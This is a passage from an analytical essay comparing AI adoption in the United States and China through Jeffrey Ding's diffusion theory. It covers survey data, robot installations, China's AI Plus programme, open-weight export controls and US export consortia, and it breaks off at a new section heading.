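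All this measures sellers' interest, and 19 companies lead all 33 groups. Selection does not bring an export contract, as Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) points out. It is too early to say whether foreign governments will buy what the groups offer.

Winter-Levy and Tawil doubted in June that the programme was well designed to win them over. They thought it would mostly approve deals that companies would have made anyway, and noted that its first project went to South Korea, already a close ally. They admit that supporting other deals is hard, because deals that need government help are the most likely to be commercially unsustainable, and the markets where China is a serious competitor are the ones where governments most want to keep ties with both the United States and China. They would have officials choose the countries that matter, ask what those countries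 need and let American companies compete to supply it.

The programme also has to work alongside the chip controls. On the day the department announced the consortia, it released the November rule, which made it harder to export advanced chips to Brazil and Indonesia, among other countries. Lu and Winter-Levy had listed both among the markets Washington should concentrate on. The rule includes an exemption for American companies, so an American cloud provider in Jakarta can import chips more easily than an Indonesian one. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had promised the opposite in India earlier in the year, saying of the infrastructure American companies would build for partner countries, "They build it; it's yours." Faster licence reviews for the chosen consortia could ease the conflict between the programme and the controls, if the department finds the staff to carry them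 out.

### Which export policies fit the theory?

Ding's theory counts against selling China chips that American companies would otherwise use, because such sales help a rival adopt AI and slow adoption at home. The objection is weaker for chips that no American company wants, but these would also help Chinese businesses. Ding opposes the controls for other reasons, so he need not accept this conclusion as a guide to policy. Still, the objection means Huang could not base his case on the theory.

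The theory also suggests that exports can't make up for slow adoption at home, and Ding thinks Japan's experience with electronics shows this. Even if the Commerce Department filled every export order, that would not help small American businesses use AI.

Some exports could help American adopters indirectly. A model costs about the same to develop however many people use it, so foreign customers can share the expense and American ones may pay less. This works only while suppliers can expand capacity, because when chips are scarce, foreign customers use computing power that American firms could have used.

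The theory is more useful for deciding how to export to countries that are not rivals than whether to. If skills limit adoption, a government that receives a data centre without people who can use it will get little from it and may not buy another. GovAI's proposal includes training and technical help partly for this reason, and both fit Ding's account well.

The diffusion theory doesn't address whether Brazil should rent AI services from Amazon or Alibaba. Brazil gets the productivity gains either way, and Alibaba's income from Brazil does little to spread AI through Chinese factories. Americans might still care a great deal which company Brazil chooses. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* predicts that American standards will spread with American technology, and others worry about espionage or propaganda. These arguments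 concern influence and control over supply chains, which Ding told the Senate in 2023 were largely outside his theory.

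## Which country is putting AI to use faster?

It is not clear whether China or the United States is putting AI to use faster, because nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of businesses in both countries the same question. Chinese factories install far more robots, while American businesses are probably still ahead in cloud computing. Estimates of how many people use chatbots are too rough to show which country is ahead.

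If China invents well but adopts slowly, the diffusion theory implies that it is a weaker economic rival than its research would suggest, and that Washington can be patient. Ding gave senators this advice in 2023, telling them to "keep calm and avoid overhyping China's AI capabilities". If China is adopting AI faster than the United States, the theory implies that America is losing the most important part of the competition and should hurry to get AI into its own businesses. Ding wanted the government to invest in adoption in either case, so the evidence mainly affects how urgent that investment is.

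### Ding's case for a Chinese deficit

Ding's broadest evidence comes from the Global Innovation Index, in which the World Intellectual Property Organization ranks countries on many indicators. He sorted indicators from the 2020 edition into those that reflect innovation capacity, such as the research spending of a country's top three companies, and those that reflect diffusion capacity, such as links between businesses and universities. China's average rank for innovation was 13.8, close to the American average of 11.9, but its average for diffusion was 47.2, about 20 places behind the American average of 26.9.

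The United States also ranked lower on diffusion than on innovation, by 15 places. A country near the top of one list is likely to rank lower on another, because it has more room to fall than to rise. The 20-place gap between the countries is therefore better evidence for Ding's argument than China's own 33-place drop.

The result also depends on how he grouped the indicators. He counts the quality of a country's top three universities as a sign of innovation capacity. Size improves a country's rank on this measure because a larger country has more universities that could be excellent, but it doesn't help a typical firm work with a typical university. Average ranks also don't show how far apart countries are, since two countries ten places apart may be nearly identical.

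Ding's other figures were several years old when he presented them. A 2017 index of access to and use of information technology ranked China 83rd, 67 places below the United States. In 2018, American firms had an average cloud adoption rate of over 85 percent, more than double the Chinese rate. He acknowledged that China had spread mobile payments and high-speed rail very successfully, but considered them exceptions.

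He also compared how many universities could train AI engineers, counting those where at least one researcher had published at least one paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020–2021, 159 American universities and 29 Chinese ones met this standard. This is an odd measure for his purpose, because publishing at a leading conference is a sign of innovation capacity, and a college can train competent engineers without doing it. In a June 2026 interview with the Swiss bank UBS, Ding described the people he would like to count: developers who can take an open model, adapt it to one industry's data and show how a company could use it. Counting them would test his theory much better than counting universities.

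All these figures predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They show how ready China was to adopt AI, but they are weak evidence of how much of today's AI it has adopted. China was also much poorer than the United States, and firms in poorer countries tend to have fewer computers and less software. If low income explains much of China's deficit, the deficit should shrink as the country grows richer.

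Ding nevertheless drew a firm conclusion from them in *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit*, a September 2024 Foreign Policy Research Institute essay. He wrote that much of Washington's policy towards Chinese technology rested on a mistaken belief that China was about to become a scientific superpower.

### How many American businesses use AI?

The best American figures come from the Census Bureau. It has a panel of 1.2 million businesses and sends questions to 200,000 of them every two weeks, so each business answers about once every twelve weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). A business counts as a user if it used AI in the previous two weeks. In the latest figures, 25.0 percent of businesses use AI and 28.2 percent expect to use it within six months (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The second figure probably includes most current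 users, since the bureau asks every business about its plans.

Businesses have predicted their own AI adoption fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent planned to be using AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption at the end of June was in line with those plans. In late 2026, adoption was 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier.

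Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about "any of its business functions", so a bakery that uses a chatbot only to write emails counts as a user. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, about 12 percent said yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30 percent said yes to the new one by February 2026. The new wording almost certainly caused most of that jump, so treating the two series as one would greatly overstate the growth in AI use at large American companies.

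In October 2026 the bureau changed the wording again to ask about "Super Intelligence", the new official term, though the question still mentions the old name. Nobody knows yet whether the change affects the answers.

AI use varies widely by business size and industry. By October 2026, 40.7 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3 percent of those with one to four employees and 21.1 percent of those with five to nine. Lichtenberg reports that more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms use it. In retail, the share was around 14 percent in May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

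Because large firms use AI more, the result also depends on whether one counts firms or jobs. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of American firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that those firms had 32 percent of all firms' employees. Not all of those employees use AI themselves.

Surveys of executives produce much higher figures. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 percent of firms actively use AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. More than a third of those respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, so the survey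 doesn't show what a typical small company does.

Payments are harder to exaggerate than survey answers. Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, counts a customer as an AI user if it paid for an AI product that month. Benaich reports that 55.9 percent of Ramp's customers met that definition in September 2026. But Ramp's customers are unlikely to be typical American businesses, and a company may pay for software that its staff never open. The measure also leaves out companies that use only free tools.

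The share of workers who say they use AI falls between the results of the two kinds of business survey. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025, when the Census Bureau's figure for firms was about 18 percent. Both figures can be right, because large firms employ many workers and a manager answering the Census survey may not know which of her staff use a chatbot.

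Bove (2026), in *By every measure, U.S. companies are winning on AI adoption*, argues that American businesses lead the world. The argument rests on a comparison with Europe by Brookings, a Washington think tank, which found that 43 percent of American workers used AI on the job, compared with 32 percent of European workers. This does not show that American businesses are ahead of Chinese ones.

### What the Chinese surveys measure

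Surveys of Chinese businesses report high adoption of AI. *Over 80% of China's businesses already use generative AI* (Gordon, 2024) covered a survey by the American software company SAS in which more than 80 percent of Chinese business leaders said they were using generative AI, a higher share than among their peers in other countries. The figure is a share of business leaders, not of businesses as the headline states, and the two are easy to confuse.

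The *Deloitte-HKU AI Adoption Index 2026*, which covers mainland China and Hong Kong, calls adoption "nearly universal among businesses". The University of Hong Kong (HKU) acknowledges that the sample leans towards large enterprises. Some 44 percent of the firms had more than 5,000 employees, and another 37 percent had between 1,000 and 5,000. About 70 percent of the respondents were chief executives or heads of technology or information.

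A fairer comparison for these results is McKinsey's nearly nine in ten, which suggests that large Chinese companies look much like large companies elsewhere. The Census Bureau's 25 percent is a misleading comparison because it includes smaller businesses and counts only use in the past two weeks. The American figure would rise to about 41 percent if the bureau surveyed only businesses with at least 250 employees, and probably much further if it asked only chief executives of companies with thousands of staff about any use at all.

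Ding told UBS that he ignores surveys of this kind because respondents interpret the question differently and embellish their answers. His criticism applies less to the Census Bureau's survey, since the bureau asks a broad sample about a fixed period and has no product to sell. But the Chinese surveys leave out almost all small firms far from the big cities, and those firms matter most to his theory.

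### Counting people instead of businesses

Microsoft uses the same method to estimate AI use in many countries. It measures the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product at least once in a given period, according to its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). It starts with anonymised records from its own software and adjusts them for the other devices people use, internet access and population. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports Microsoft's estimates for the first half of 2025 as 26.3 percent for the United States and 15.4 percent for China.

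The estimate for China is doubtful, so this supports Ding less strongly than it first appears to. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft has limited coverage in parts of the country. The problem could be serious. China has roughly 970 million people aged 15 to 64, so 15.4 percent would be about 150 million users. Yet ByteDance's chatbot Doubao alone has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues.

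Some of the difference reflects growth since early 2025, and some of Doubao's users are children, pensioners or people with two accounts. But Microsoft's records come mainly from Windows computers, and many Chinese people presumably use chatbots on their phones. If all of Doubao's users were of working age, they would make up about 36 percent of that age group. 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Microsoft's latest estimate for the United States as 33.0 percent, for the second quarter of 2026. These numbers make it hard to argue that the United States is ahead, though I would not conclude from them that China is.

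Personal use is also a poor guide to use at work. Microsoft estimates that 47.8 percent of working-age people in France used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 31.3 percent in the United States, yet Brookings found that American workers use it on the job more than Europeans do. The United States ranks 21st on Microsoft's measure, which covers 147 economies according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* says the country leads the world in AI innovation but not in adoption. That closely resembles a diffusion deficit, except that Ding is interested in what businesses do.

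### Robots and cloud computing

China's clearest lead is in factories. It installed 295,000 industrial robots in the latest year covered by Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, compared with 34,200 in the United States, according to Product Impact Pod's *Stanford's AI Index Proves the US Can't Buy Its Way*. China has about four times as many people, so it installed roughly twice as many robots per person. Its lead per factory worker is smaller still, because a larger share of its people work in factories.

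In 2023 Ding listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses were slow to adopt, citing Chinese sources from 2019 and 2020. That part of his case now looks out of date. But many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and use no AI, so the figures are better evidence of fast automation in Chinese factories than of AI use.

American manufacturers have been slow to adopt both robots and AI. In an official survey from 2023, only 8.3 percent had adopted robots, and 55 percent neither had them nor thought the technology applied to their business, according to ITIF's *I Haven't Worked in Industry, But I'm Right About America's Robot Problem* (2025). *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8 percent of plants used any AI in 2021, based on a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 manufacturing establishments.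 The share was far lower when the researchers accounted for how intensively plants used it.

McElheran and colleagues also found that plants with cloud computing and predictive analytics were more likely to use AI, whereas older on-site computer systems made no such difference. This somewhat supports Ding's view that cloud use is a sign of readiness for AI. He told UBS in 2026 that China still significantly trails the United States in cloud computing and in keeping business records digitally, but he gave no new figures.

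### Has AI changed how businesses work?

Most AI surveys use a standard of adoption that a factory owner in 1900 would have met by buying a dynamo, even while keeping the old shafts and belts. Ding's theory is about what happened after owners rearranged their factories, and hardly any of the figures above measure the equivalent for AI.

About half of American workers use AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, according to Gallup polling that Bove cites, but that figure includes people who rarely use it. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, although more than two-thirds of them used it regularly. The Census Bureau has begun to ask more useful questions, such as whether businesses have retrained staff, changed their workflows or bought new technology because of AI. Answers to the same questions from Chinese businesses would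 be more valuable than another estimate of how many use AI.

Software development has changed the most. Microsoft reports that AI agents were involved in 2.3 million completed code changes on the code-sharing site GitHub in March 2026, up from 83,000 in May 2025. But these figures are worldwide, so they don't compare countries, and a company can produce far more code without producing much more of value.

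Ding suggests tracking how many tokens each sector uses, as a rough sign of how much organisations pay for and deploy AI. He admits that some of this use may be wasteful. Bove reports that employees at several leading technology companies now compete to use the most tokens, and that Uber spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding in four months. Ding also suggests counting job advertisements in each industry for people such as machine-learning engineers. This measure is harder to inflate because companies have to pay the engineers they hire.

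Productivity data do not yet show a clear effect. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives reported that AI had made no difference to their firms' productivity over the previous three years, though on average the executives surveyed expected it to add 1.4 percent over the next three. The Brookings researchers estimated that AI saved 2.3 percent of American working hours, or about 55 minutes in a 40-hour week, but saved time raises output only if people use it productively. Lichtenberg concludes that AI so far looks more like a boom in capital spending than a productivity revolution. Spending on data centres can raise American growth even if no ordinary business uses them well, so growth figures are not a good measure of adoption.

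Ding expects the gains to take decades, so the lack of a clear effect does not count against his theory. But we also cannot yet use the theory to judge which country is ahead, because neither has reached the stage at which he thinks the difference appears.

### Is the deficit closing?

In March 2025, on the Sinica Podcast episode *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, the journalist Kaiser Kuo asked Ding whether China's strong technology companies and new enthusiasm for open-source AI might be closing its diffusion deficit. More than a year later, Ding was still confident in the United States. He told UBS that it "would be very surprising for China to emerge as the leader" in spreading AI through a whole economy, and that the United States had a much larger margin for failure. He said DeepSeek showed that China had exceptional firms at the frontier, but that AI spread less easily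 from such firms to small businesses there than in the United States. He worried most that American limits on foreign students and cuts to education would erode the US lead.

Ding also says that Chinese companies are less willing than American ones to pay for subscriptions to language models. This is probably true, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because Chinese developers give away many of their best models, and a company that runs a free model on its own computers needs no subscription.

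Other writers think China is already ahead. Pensalwar (2026) and six co-authors, including the Yale management professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, write in *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* that American businesses are adopting AI more slowly than China. They consider this as serious a weakness as leaky chip controls and want Congress to deal with both. The evidence supports their claim about adoption if it refers to robots, but the surveys of Chinese executives cover too few small firms to support it for businesses in general.

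Y. Tony Yang, a professor at George Washington University, made the same point in Asia Times in June 2026: "America is building AI; China is deploying it." He points out that developers download Chinese open models more than any others, and that Airbnb uses one for customer service. But Airbnb is an American company, so this is an example of America deploying Chinese AI. Worldwide downloads show that Chinese models are popular, but we can't tell from them whether a clinic in Gansu uses one. Yang also mentions that the Chinese company Unitree has made more than 5,000 humanoid robots, which is few compared with the 295,000 industrial robots China installed in a year.

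### What can be compared

| What people measured | United States | China | Is the comparison fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud use by businesses, 2018 | Over 85% | Less than half the American rate | Roughly, but it is old |
| People aged 15–64 using generative AI, first half of 2025 | 26.3% | 15.4% | Same method, but doubtful for China |
| Industrial robots installed in a year | 34,200 | 295,000 | Yes, for automation more than for AI |
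| Businesses using AI, 2026 | 25.0%, all sizes | "Nearly universal", mostly large firms | No |

Even the fair comparisons mostly show how much each country uses AI, and a country that is behind can still be adopting it faster. The Census Bureau's figures suggest that the share of American businesses using AI rose by about seven percentage points during 2026. To say whether China was faster, we would need two figures, about a year apart, from the same Chinese survey, and the survey would have to include small firms.

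Most plausibly, each country leads in a different part of the economy. China is ahead in automating factories, and the United States is probably ahead in offices and services, where cloud computing and digital records matter most. That would fit Ding's comparison of China with Japan in the 1980s. But the evidence for the American lead is much weaker than for China's, because it relies on old cloud figures and Ding's own judgement.

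This evidence is too limited to justify the calm that Ding recommended in 2023 or to show that the United States has fallen behind. Small American businesses use AI at little more than half the rate of large ones, and Lichtenberg reports that growth in AI use has slowed among those with fewer than ten employees. On Ding's theory, these would be reasons to promote adoption at home even if China were making no progress.

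## How does China's government promote the use of AI?

China's government promotes the use of AI mainly through AI Plus, a national programme that covers almost the whole economy. Ministries set goals, local governments compete to meet them, and the state pays part of the cost through subsidies and investment funds. If Jeffrey Ding is right that China is good at inventing technology but slow to adopt it, slow adoption is the weakness AI Plus ought to correct. State support has helped produce many models, robots and companies, but nobody seems to have shown yet that it has made ordinary Chinese businesses more productive.

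### The targets

Beijing introduced its AI Plus initiative in 2024. In August 2025, the State Council, the executive branch of the central government, set out the details in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The document covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation. Its proposals include using AI in crop breeding, elder care, carbon markets, and public tenders.

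The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The devices include AI-powered phones and computers, connected cars, smart home appliances, wearables and robots. The State Council doesn't say what the percentages are measured against, but they are not the share of businesses that use AI. If every new phone had AI features and people replaced their phones every three years, two-thirds of all phones would count as new smart devices after two years, even if no factory or clinic had changed how it works.

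The supporting measures are closer to what Ding means by adoption. The State Council wants AI education at every level, common technical standards, affordable computing power, and pilot centres where companies can try out applications. It also wants officials to tolerate failed experiments, which is sensible because nobody knows in advance how a steelworks, for example, should reorganise its work around AI.

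Manufacturing has a much more detailed plan, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other government bodies drew up in December 2025. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) sets goals for 2027. By then, manufacturers should be making deep use of three to five general-purpose large models, and every branch of industry should have its own specialised models. The goals also include 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets, 500 typical applications for other factories to copy, and 1,000 benchmark companies. An appendix even covers individual processes, such as controlling the heat in a cement kiln or the tension of yarn.

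Most of these goals are counts of things that officials can commission or select. A ministry could name 1,000 benchmark companies without the next 100,000 companies changing anything. From Ding's point of view, a more promising goal is to develop service companies that "understand AI and know industry". These companies would adapt models for factories without AI engineers. They would be much like the developers whom Ding told UBS he would like to count. The ministries also plan to send teams of experts round industrial parks and to publish directories of good service companies.

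### From Beijing to the factory floor

After the central government has given a signal, ministries write plans for their own sectors. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which coordinates AI Plus, did this for energy in *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025). Provinces and cities then turn the national plans into local ones. Leia Wang writes in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that local officials change posts every three to five years, so they prefer investments that show measurable progress before their next review.

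The manufacturing plan encourages local governments to issue "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which reduce what a company pays to develop and use AI. Some provinces and cities cover up to 30 percent of the cost of innovative automation projects, or offer discounts on humanoid robots, according to *Embodied AI*, a report from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. A voucher is much more useful to a factory that knows what it wants but can't afford it than to one that has nobody to make the system work.

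The state also invests in AI companies through "guidance funds", which put public money into industries the government favours. Wang reports that these funds have commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion), though not all has been paid in. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford University brief, estimates that they invested $912 billion over a decade. About 23 percent of this, or $210 billion, went to AI-related companies. According to the brief, it is unclear whether the innovation was worth the money.

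State money became more important as foreign and private investors withdrew. In 2024 it made up 82 percent of new contributions to Chinese venture capital funds. The newest national fund started with 100 billion yuan from the government, which hopes to attract a trillion more from regional and private investors. Some accounts give the trillion as the size of the fund, which overstates the government's own commitment tenfold.

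New products also need customers who will put up with their faults. The ministries therefore encourage state-owned companies and leading manufacturers to be the first to use them and to open their factories to large trials. In March 2026 China also released its first national standards for humanoid robots. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) expects these standards to speed up adoption because suppliers will use the same interfaces and tests.

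Training is the part of the programme closest to Ding's skill infrastructure. The manufacturing ministries want forecasts of which skills industry will need, and courses that train people in both AI and a particular kind of manufacturing. A separate plan, translated by Georgetown University's CSET as the *"AI + Education" Action Plan*, covers schools and universities. But the manufacturing ministries' goals for 2027 include numerical targets for models, agents and datasets, and none for people trained.

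### A robot maker in Liuzhou

The Harvard researchers Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire call this a "diffusion-forward" strategy in an April 2026 working paper. According to the HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*, they argue that China treats AI as an input to production and that the state acts as an investor, owning part of the companies it supports. They agree with Ding that a country gains from AI by using it widely. He stresses the supply of ordinary engineers, but they give much more weight to state capital, dense supplier networks and large first customers.

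The main example is UBTECH, a humanoid robot maker in Shenzhen. The city government of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan in it to bring its robots into the local car industry. UBTECH also had land grants, nearby parts suppliers and factories that might use the robots. It reportedly built its first Walker S2 robot in Liuzhou in June 2025 and its thousandth that December. It has spent an average of 62.4 percent of its revenue on research and development over the years, which few companies could do for long without patient investors.

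Open models helped too. Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025) describe UBTECH robots that worked as a team in a factory, using a model based on DeepSeek's R1. Because DeepSeek had published R1, UBTECH could adapt it instead of training a large model from scratch.

The case is good evidence that Chinese governments and companies can scale up production very quickly, but weaker evidence of adoption, because most humanoids are still being trialled. UBTECH's founder has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. China made 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90 percent of the world's total, but many went to training centres and research laboratories. It made 556,000 ordinary industrial robots that year.

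Humanoid robots also cost too much. MERICS puts the average price at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan and cites a Chinese securities firm's estimate that they become worth buying at 160,000. That is two years' pay for a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year, so the estimate assumes that one robot replaces one worker. A 400,000-yuan robot that does half a worker's job would save 40,000 yuan a year and take ten years to pay for itself, not counting electricity and repairs.

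Longer hours could change this. The Walker S2 can replace its own batteries, so in principle it can work day and night. If it covered three shifts at half a person's speed, it would do the work of one and a half people, save 120,000 yuan a year and pay for itself in a little over three years. Without subsidies, few factories are likely to buy humanoids in large numbers until the robots become cheaper, faster or reliable enough to leave alone overnight.

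Better robots depend partly on American technology. Most of the leading Chinese makers use Nvidia's software and its Jetson modules, small computers that go inside the robot. Washington has concentrated on restricting chips for data centres, and these modules remain mostly uncontrolled. Anyone who wanted chip controls to slow the use of AI in Chinese factories, as the diffusion theory might suggest, would have to consider the modules too.

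### Did Beijing choose adoption?

Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University who often meets government officials, believes Chinese leaders considered the race to artificial general intelligence and chose to do something more useful. In his September 2025 essay *China's AI Strategy*, he says American developers expect a general model to become godlike all at once, and compares them to Daoists seeking immortality. He likens Chinese AI to a skilled craftsman who keeps getting better at particular jobs in mines, ports and hospitals.

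Di has an interest in presenting his country's position as wise, but the timing supports his account. In his testimony to Congress, *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, Kyle Chan (2026) traces the emphasis on applications to a 2017 national plan, five years before the main chip controls. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents an imaginary debate over whether China is racing to build general AI, and concludes that the sceptic has the better case about the government, which has no central project to build it.

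On the other reading, China had little choice. Chan reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. With so much less money and computing power, China would probably concentrate on cheap models and practical uses whatever its leaders preferred. DeepSeek and Alibaba still talk about building general AI, and the government has not abandoned the frontier either. The State Council wants "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, and MIIT wants better chips for training models.

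Chan describes China as running several AI races at once, for efficiency, adoption, physical products and domestic chips. In most of them, chip scarcity and government policy push in the same direction. For example, many Chinese models activate only some of their parameters for each token, which saves scarce chips and makes the models cheaper for factories to run. Chan develops the same argument in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

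When Beijing could get more chips, it kept most of Nvidia's H200s out of the mainland. A government that expected a short and decisive race to general AI would probably have let them in. Moonshot, by contrast, relies on computing power abroad. The first reading therefore seems to fit officials better, and the second fits the laboratories.

In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen doubts that adoption and frontier research are really alternatives. He calls breakthroughs in frontier models perhaps the most important influence on the whole process. Models trained on text do not give a robot the distance to a moving part or its position half a second later. If someone builds a model that does, Chinese robot makers could gain more from it than anyone else. They would still need suppliers, customers and factory experience to use it.

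### Will the best models stay free?

Open-weight models help adoption because a company can adapt one to its own data without paying the developer. The State Council wants universities to reward staff and students for contributing to open-source projects. MIIT also promotes servers with a Chinese model preinstalled, which should suit factories without specialists.

Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that publishing a model also helps its developer cope with a shortage of chips. If users run the model themselves, the developer doesn't have to supply the computing power. The developer gives up some income but gains attention, investors and recruits.

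Chinese officials have begun to worry about giving foreigners access to the country's top AI models. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed limits on such access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Later that month, Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in the same speech. Webster concludes that Beijing had not decided how to balance the two.

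On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan Ho-him, Associated Press, 2026). It could also restrict models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

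The draft has large exceptions. It would not apply to technology that developers have already released as open source, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreign customers could also keep using a restricted model over the internet while it runs on the developer's own computers. That would suit a government that wants foreign customers without handing over the model itself.

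Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute had predicted two weeks earlier, in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026), that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain free to download. Catherine Thorbecke is less alarmed, arguing in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is showing it can stop the flow of open models but isn't doing so now. The ministries took comments on the draft until November 15.

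Even strict controls might do little harm to AI adoption in China. At four bits per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, so a company would need 13 Nvidia H100s just to hold it in memory. Few small manufacturers could run such a model themselves, and many factory tasks need only a small one. Chinese companies could also keep renting the largest models from their developers. The greater risk is that developers become cautious and stop publishing models below the threshold too.

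### Price wars and idle data centres

When Beijing names a favoured industry, local governments and investors tend to crowd into it. China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, many nearly identical. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, called this a serious waste of computing power. More than 150 manufacturers have since gone into humanoid robots. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies closed or deregistered in the two years before Wang wrote.

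Data centres followed the same pattern. Developers proposed more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside the western provinces where Beijing wanted them. Many centres have since stood idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and investors have scrapped more than 100 projects. Much of the idle capacity is less advanced than the kind Liang found to be scarce. Local officials may have cared more about finishing buildings before their next review than about which chips went into them.

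The funding system also makes investors impatient. Guidance funds nominally last 15 to 20 years, but private managers closer to the companies want their money back in three to five years. More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals let investors demand repayment if a company misses a target, and in about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. Ding expects a general-purpose technology to take decades to deliver its economic benefits. Founders who may have to repay investors themselves within five years have good reason to work on something quicker.

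Wang nevertheless thinks the waste serves a purpose. Competition among too many companies ruins investors but makes the technology cheap, which helps it spread. The price of using Chinese models over the internet fell by more than 90 percent. Electric vehicles went through a similar cycle, in which about 400 of some 500 new companies closed and the survivors became formidable exporters.

The argument is persuasive where price keeps customers away. But if businesses lack people who know what to do with a model, as Ding would expect, cutting its price further will not help them much. Beijing seems torn about price competition. Xi has called for an end to the "disorderly" kind, and the manufacturing plan warns against it, but the same plan calls for many more models, agents and companies.

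### Who counts the lost jobs?

MERICS reports that China has youth unemployment of around 17 percent and a shortage of 5 million workers in the AI industry. Better training might help unemployed graduates fill those jobs, but successful AI adoption could raise youth unemployment further. Chen expects AI to replace administrative, analytical and junior professional work before it replaces electricians. Di thinks that Chinese AI will hit science and engineering graduates especially hard, although students have been choosing those subjects because they seemed safe.

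Local officials have little reason to find out how many people lose their jobs to automation. Chen explains that AI companies cluster in a few rich cities whose factories and services rely on migrant workers. These workers are usually still registered in their home towns, and access to public services depends on registration. The officials who promote automation in Suzhou or Shenzhen therefore have no formal responsibility for many of the people it displaces. If those workers go home, another local government has to deal with their unemployment.

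The State Council wants better assessments of the risks to employment, and MERICS sees signs in the latest Five-Year Plan that the central government is paying more attention to them. But Chen says there are no credible estimates, for China or anywhere else, of how many jobs AI creates and destroys. Transformer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* warns that each point of growth from AI could bring a matching increase in social disruption. If that happened, the government might slow adoption to protect stability.

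### Results so far

The most impressive figures are for AI use. Chinese public clouds processed 536.7 trillion tokens in the first half of 2025, nearly five times as many as in all of 2024. This was still only about 2,100 tokens per person per day, or roughly two short chatbot exchanges. The growth also came before the State Council set out AI Plus in detail, so falling prices and the excitement over DeepSeek probably explain more of it than AI Plus does.

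By early 2026 the internet regulator had registered more than 1,177 generative AI services, nearly a quarter of them run by state-linked organisations. This figure doesn't measure how many clinics or workshops use the services. China's lead in industrial robots began before AI Plus, so the programme did not cause it.

Chen expects us to learn much more over the next two or three years. AI deployment is still concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai, according to his paper with Rithmire. Ding would judge progress by small businesses in places like Qinghai, and there is hardly any evidence about them yet.

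## How far has American policy turned to adoption, and would the proposed measures work?

American officials talk about AI adoption much more than they did in 2023, but the federal government has put little new money into promoting it and has held back funds from its main programme for helping small manufacturers use new technology. Analysts have proposed at least half a dozen measures to promote adoption further. Advice to small firms has the best evidence, though the good studies predate ChatGPT. For most of the other proposals, researchers have measured effects on wages, jobs or patents, but nobody seems to have tested whether more businesses use AI as a result.

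### How Washington came round to adoption

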